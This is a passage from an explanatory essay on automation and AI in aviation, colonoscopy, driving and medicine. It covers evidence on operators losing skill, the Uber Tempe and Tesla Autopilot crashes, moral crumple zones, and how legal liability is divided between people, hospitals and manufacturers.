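| First seconds | The copilot flying the aircraft pulls the nose up, and it starts to climb and lose speed |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the copilot keeps commanding nose-up |
| About 1 minute | The speed sensors are working again |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

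At first, the crew only had to keep roughly the same pitch and engine power, which would have held the aircraft close to level flight until the speed readings returned. Other crews had come through similar failures safely. The copilot's first movements look like those of someone unprepared, but surprise alone can't easily explain why the crew failed to recover from the stall in the minutes that followed.

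French investigators found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had never had a proper chance to learn these skills, so they had not lost them through disuse. Bainbridge feared something similar for later generations of operators.

The aircraft's stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and the warning stopped. It sounded again when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Better training or a better warning might have saved the flight.

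### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence that doctors may lose skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The centres had joined a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

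The study covered 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Their main measure was the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth.

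| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in detection during examinations without AI was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

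If the fall is real, it also affects how to interpret trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI. Before these centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI appeared to improve detection. A trial that started after AI was introduced would not have included the original 28.4% rate.

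The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have found less because the extra work left them tired or hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to test this.

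Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software's marks may search less actively when it is off. That would be closer to unreadiness than to lost skill, and might be quicker to reverse.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

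| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a modest loss, but probably not one as large as in Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The less experienced group's results are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some did few examinations in the last phase.

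Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' performance over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half its endoscopy rooms, though doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. The researchers respond in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it, and that the patients may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

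The Polish result is therefore a reason to keep checking how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of lasting skill loss. In a published reply to letters, Budzyń and two colleagues accept that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Pilots and controllers

The evidence on pilots is somewhat stronger. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap in accuracy.

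Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge had warned that mental skills like these could decline as well as manual ones. An airline that measured only how smoothly its pilots flew could easily miss a decline in the mental skills.

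The evidence on air traffic controllers is mostly self-reported. Cindy Hendrikse, who used to work in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa and several other countries for her doctoral research at the University of Cape Town. In an August 2026 article on allAfrica, she writes that they reported overreliance on automation, declining manual skills, and a higher workload when automation failed. She fears that some may no longer have enough experience to control traffic procedurally, which means separating aircraft by position reports and fixed rules instead of radar.

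She gives no sample size, and a survey can't measure how much skill anyone has lost. Her research began with a rise in South African aviation incidents after new systems arrived, including a 77% increase in 2021–22. But flying was also recovering from the pandemic then, so the rise doesn't by itself show that controllers had become less capable.

### Practice by hand and in simulators

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling time for doctors to work or do simulations with AI off, and separately checking how they perform with and without it. They prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", because doctors may be giving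 more attention to other parts of the examination. In their view, it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong.

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. Doctors in the Polish study were already doing nearly half their examinations without AI, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, yet their detection rate still fell, though the fall may have had another cause. If AI does improve detection, patients examined on practice days may also be worse off.

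Manual practice in normal conditions also does little to prepare people for rare failures. Pilots can fly hundreds of approaches by hand without experiencing a high-altitude stall. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, and US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls since 2019. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving as well as fixed responses.

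Private drivers get neither kind of training. Someone who lets the car do all the motorway driving may take over only in fog or roadworks, and nobody checks whether they still can.

Automation can also build skill if it is used to teach. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes surgical trainees who practised suturing with software that showed them an expert's movements. They continued to outperform a control group when working without guidance. The trainees still did the suturing themselves, so they got the practice that automation usually removes.

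### Does it matter if the machine is reliable enough?

Supporters of machine authority can argue that losing some skill at colonoscopy or driving matters little if the machine rarely fails, just as few people worry about being slow at long division because calculators are reliable. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection among doctors at every skill level. If patients are better off nearly all the time, a worse result on the occasional day without AI may be acceptable.

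Whether AI helps patients overall depends on three detection rates. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 35% of patients, while doctors working without it find them in 28% if they have kept in practice and 22% if they have not. Compared with never installing the software, detection is seven points higher when it is on and six points lower when it is off. Patients therefore come out ahead unless it is off more than 54% of the time, so ordinary outages would hardly matter. In the Polish data, detection with AI was lower than it had been before doctors started using AI, so even perfect reliability would not make up for the loss. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows why a hospital should measure its doctors' performance before it installs the software.

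The argument also requires the machine to handle the hard cases. A Level 3 car doesn't, because it passes them to the driver, but a robotaxi can if it is able to stop safely on its own when it can't continue. Bainbridge thought failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She said designers should not build the system if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

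Someone also has to plan for outages. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could suddenly remove AI support from health professionals who had come to depend on it. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies for a few days, but not for months. Stopping is more harmful on the road. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions and blocked traffic.

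Air traffic control is harder still because controllers must continue to separate the aircraft already in the air, even if managers hold departures. An outage of a system like DLR's digital controller could leave one person with two people's traffic and too little recent practice. A backup system can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the fault that disabled the first. Without such a backup, managers would have to limit traffic to what the controllers on duty could handle by hand, giving up much of the extra capacity automation was meant to provide.

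## Who answers when something goes wrong?

A court can hold someone responsible for failing to take over from a machine even if they had too little time or practice to do it. When a machine does most of a job and a person supervises, the person usually loses more control than responsibility. Responsibility shifts to the company mainly when no one is supervising, as in a robotaxi, though some recent verdicts and laws have begun to give companies part of it even when someone is.

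### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology's reputation in a similar way. When a system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later called for better control-room design, but also said in its report that human failures had turned a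 minor incident into a major accident.

Elish finds the same pattern in the coverage of Air France Flight 447, which focused on the pilots even though Airbus had already begun replacing the type of speed sensor that iced up. She adds that, under certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed if the handover then goes badly.

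Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public only after long inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

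She studied public perceptions, not court decisions, and in both of her main examples the operators did make matters worse. The idea fits a case only if the person was blamed for more than they controlled, and determining that requires a close look at who could have prevented the accident.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the final seconds:

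| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent, too late to avoid it |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer left |
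| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, investigators found that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also decided that the system should not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and left that braking to the operator. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking were off while Uber's software was driving.

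The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut operators from two per car to one, and rarely checked the video it had of them at work.

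Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. A year later, prosecutors from a neighbouring county found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

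The Tempe crash is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have prevented the death and was watching television instead, so she deserved some of the blame. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means Uber should have expected and planned for it. Although several parties contributed to the crash and Uber paid money, only Vasquez was criminally charged, and she was convicted.

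### Do people blame the human more?

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked people to judge stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some stories, a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other monitoring. If only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one, and it made little difference whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, as in Tempe, people blamed the machine less than the human.

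Some of this could be two parties dividing the blame between them. To check, the researchers included an imaginary car with two machine drivers. When both drivers failed, the main machine driver's average blame rating was 68.0 if its monitor was another machine and 57.2 if its monitor was human. The machine had made the same mistake each time, so having a human monitor seems to have reduced its blame. The effect disappeared in stories where the car had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

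Awad and colleagues worried that juries would let makers of shared-control cars off too lightly, and suggested that federal rules might work better than lawsuits. But *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to manufacturers and the government when an autonomous vehicle crashed than when a human driver did. In another, people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, even though they had no control, because the occupants should have foreseen that the car might do harm.

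People also blame the machine itself, which creates a legal problem because software can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock-jury experiment with 199 Americans that used four stories about harm involving generative AI, including one about a weight-loss plan. About 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

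If people thought of the AI as the company's product, they should have shifted its whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. Often they shifted some of it to the user or the victim instead. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it. That range is too wide to tell how large the problem is, and the stories were not about cars or hospitals. But even at the lower rate, some victims would lose money in court.

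People may also shift slightly more responsibility from a decision-maker to an adviser when the adviser is human rather than an AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the difference was about two points.

### Liability on the road

Legally, most of the responsibility for a car's driving depends on whether someone has to supervise it. The British scheme is one of the clearest:

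| | Who answers for the driving | What the person in the car still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver, though the maker may share liability for a defect | Everything a driver normally does |
| Automated driving with a fallback user | The company that obtained authorisation for the system | Taking over when asked, and matters such as insurance and roadworthiness |
| No driver | The authorised company and a licensed operator | Nothing about the driving |

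The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the fallback user a "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. Instead, the company responsible for the system answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Managers can also be prosecuted if the company hides safety information.

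The user's immunity ends soon after the car asks them to take over. The Act requires the warning period to be long enough for the user to prepare, and the car must be able to cope safely if nobody responds. But a slow or confused user still becomes legally responsible again when the period ends, which is when a takeover is most likely to go wrong. The fairness of the scheme so depends heavily on how long a warning regulators require.

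Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove that the software failed before they get paid.

The government plans to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. It moved a permit scheme for small driverless taxi and bus services forward to 2026.

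Some carmakers have accepted responsibility without waiting for legislation. Mercedes-Benz has said it will answer for its Level 3 system while it is driving, if the customer uses it properly. For years, police in California could not ticket a driverless car because traffic law assumed a human driver. Since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of the violation.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warned in 2026 against shifting responsibility to users. The FIA has an interest here because its member clubs represent motorists, but the warning is reasonable. A company can reduce its legal exposure by calling a system "driver assistance" instead of "automated driving", even if the software does nearly all the driving.

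### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A manufacturer can be held responsible for a crash even when the driver is too. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in the Florida Keys when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

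In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury evidently agreed with Tesla that McGee was mostly to blame, since it assigned him the other two-thirds, but it did not accept that his recklessness made Autopilot's design and marketing irrelevant.

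In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla's appeal is now before the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla told the court in November that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence of defects in the car and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

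Manufacturers fear that they will have to pay for their customers' bad behaviour. A trade association argued that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Drivers who get used to driver assistance predictably become inattentive, and a company that sells the system can design for that. The manufacturers would have a stronger argument if nobody could have predicted McGee's behaviour.

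The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million without changing Tesla's share of the fault.

Few other juries have considered the question, because Tesla has settled most similar cases. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that one settled case involved a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Britain's 2024 Act addresses this problem by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

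### Doctors can be liable either way

Under American malpractice law, a doctor must act as a reasonable doctor would in the same circumstances. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) says that courts generally treat AI as one of the doctor's tools, so liability for negligence still falls mainly on the doctor, and software vendors' liability is limited. Hospitals may share the liability, depending on the facts.

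A doctor who follows wrong AI advice can be liable for failing to use independent judgement, and, as Sánchez explains, one who rejects correct advice can be liable for ignoring useful information. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could also be negligent if they don't use an AI tool once it is accurate and widely used.

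Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Many doctors seem to expect to be held responsible. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents thought the clinician alone should answer for harm involving AI, and none thought the developer alone should.

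Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors are safer when they agree with the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023.

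| Dose the doctor gave | Doctor's response to the AI | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted its advice | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejected its advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted its advice | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected its advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the doctor seemed more reasonable after following the AI's advice, by about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a doctor who refused seemed more reasonable for providing standard care but less reasonable, by about the same amount, for rejecting the AI's advice. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unorthodox AI advice, but these results suggest it might not.

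The effect may have been smaller in 2023 because people had become less impressed by AI, although the two groups of participants could also have differed. Tacconelli and colleagues found a similar preference for accepting standard advice among 248 German doctors, whose views matter because German judges appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them. None of the participants in these studies heard testimony or discussed the case with others, as jurors would in a trial.

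The way a doctor works with an AI can affect whether jurors blame him for a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care. When he had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 thought so, although the patient suffered the same brain damage.

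A second reading is a sensible precaution, but here it protected the radiologist legally even though the radiologist still got the answer wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, also warns that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because lawyers can use the disagreement against them if they are wrong (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Patients then undergo needless tests, as in the BMJ's thyroid example.

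### Who blames the hospital?

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied who had read the images in a case where an endoscopic diagnosis was missed. In the first study, about 300 people, nearly all in Britain, held the hospital most responsible when AI had read the images alone. They rated its responsibility at 5.80 on average, compared with 5.10 when a doctor and AI had worked together and 4.67 when a doctor had worked alone.

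The second study, with about 600 people, compared three forms of collaboration:

| Who read the images | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| Doctor and AI, "autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| Doctor and AI, "sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Doctor and AI, "interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

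Only interactive collaboration, in which the doctor actively engaged with the AI, clearly reduced the hospital's responsibility compared with AI alone. It may also have reduced the likelihood of legal action, but that difference could be due to chance.

The participants blamed the institution more when it relied on AI, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. But their reaction gives hospitals a reason to create one. A hospital that visibly involves a doctor in the process can expect less blame, whether or not the doctor catches any errors. Patients benefit only if the collaboration also improves the diagnosis, which this study did not test.

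### When nobody reviews the result

In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device also depends partly on whether doctors can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if it provides a clear explanation of its results. The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but kept the requirement for independent review.

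A program that suggests a drug and displays the guideline behind it can reach doctors without FDA review. This makes sense if doctors use the explanation, but the exemption requires that they be able to review the reasoning, not that they have time to. The doctor becomes the main safeguard and would probably be the main defendant if the advice were wrong.

Some makers accept liability for software that works without a clinician's review. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the LumineticsCore eye-screening system, takes responsibility for the accuracy of the system's results and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic, whose software renews some prescriptions in Utah, also has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for it. That rule would benefit the association's members,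 and it would also benefit patients by making it clear whom to sue.

These companies also have a commercial reason to accept liability for their software. A family doctor who can't interpret retinal photographs is unlikely to buy software that does if the doctor has to answer for the results. Insurance also puts a price on errors, because an insurer will want to know how often the software is wrong before setting a premium.

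### New European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union is making it easier to claim against manufacturers. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after that date, while older products stay under rules from 1985. The main changes for automated systems are:

- Software, including AI, explicitly counts as a product.
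- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after sale, for example through an update it supplied or a security update it failed to supply.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when either is likely. The company can try to disprove the presumption.

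Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. If defective software and a careless doctor injure a patient, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, which may then seek a share from the doctor or hospital. But a driver whose own inattention contributed to his injury may receive less.

The patient still has to establish that the product was defective, though a legal presumption can help. Software that misses one cancer in eight isn't defective every time it misses one, just as a good radiologist isn't negligent every time they miss one. National law still governs doctors' own liability, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

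### Should liability follow control?

Billings's principle that authority should match responsibility implies that people and companies should pay for harm in proportion to their actual control over it. If nominal control were enough, a company could escape liability by giving a supervisor a brake pedal and two seconds to use it. The principle also explains what was wrong with the outcome in Tempe. Vasquez controlled where she looked, but Uber controlled the software, the braking, the size of the crew and the checks on operators.

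The best objection to dividing liability according to who had control is that it can leave nobody with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a carmaker could fix a fault for €60 million and prevent crashes that would cost €100 million. If courts assign half of the liability to drivers who could have intervened, the carmaker expects to pay €50 million, which is less than the cost of the fix. The fault then stays in the cars, even though the split may accurately reflect who had control in each crash. If the carmaker were liable for the whole loss, it would save €40 million by fixing the fault.

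A defender of the principle can reply that the carmaker had full control over whether to fix the fault, whatever the drivers did later. That is a good answer, but it makes the principle harder to apply, since nearly every accident involves someone who could have designed something better. Putting all the liability on manufacturers might also make supervisors less careful. This seems a greater risk with doctors than with drivers, who are also protecting their own lives.

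Victims may not recover their full losses when the person most at fault can't pay. Suppose a court finds that a victim lost $100,000, and that the user of an AI system was 80% at fault and the company that deployed it was 20% at fault. If each pays only its own share and the user has no money, the victim gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full amount from the company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It protects victims better, but a company could have to pay for harm that someone else mostly caused.

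Britain's insurer-first rule avoids much of this conflict for cars. The insurer pays the victim at once and can argue with the manufacturer afterwards about who was in control. A similar fund for medical AI would spare injured patients having to work out whether the doctor or the software was more at fault.

Control matters most when the penalty is a criminal conviction. An insurance scheme can pay for a mistake that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but punishing a person for one is unjust and deters nobody. By that standard, the charge against Vasquez was defensible. It is harder to explain why criminal law applied so little to the managers who left her alone in the car.
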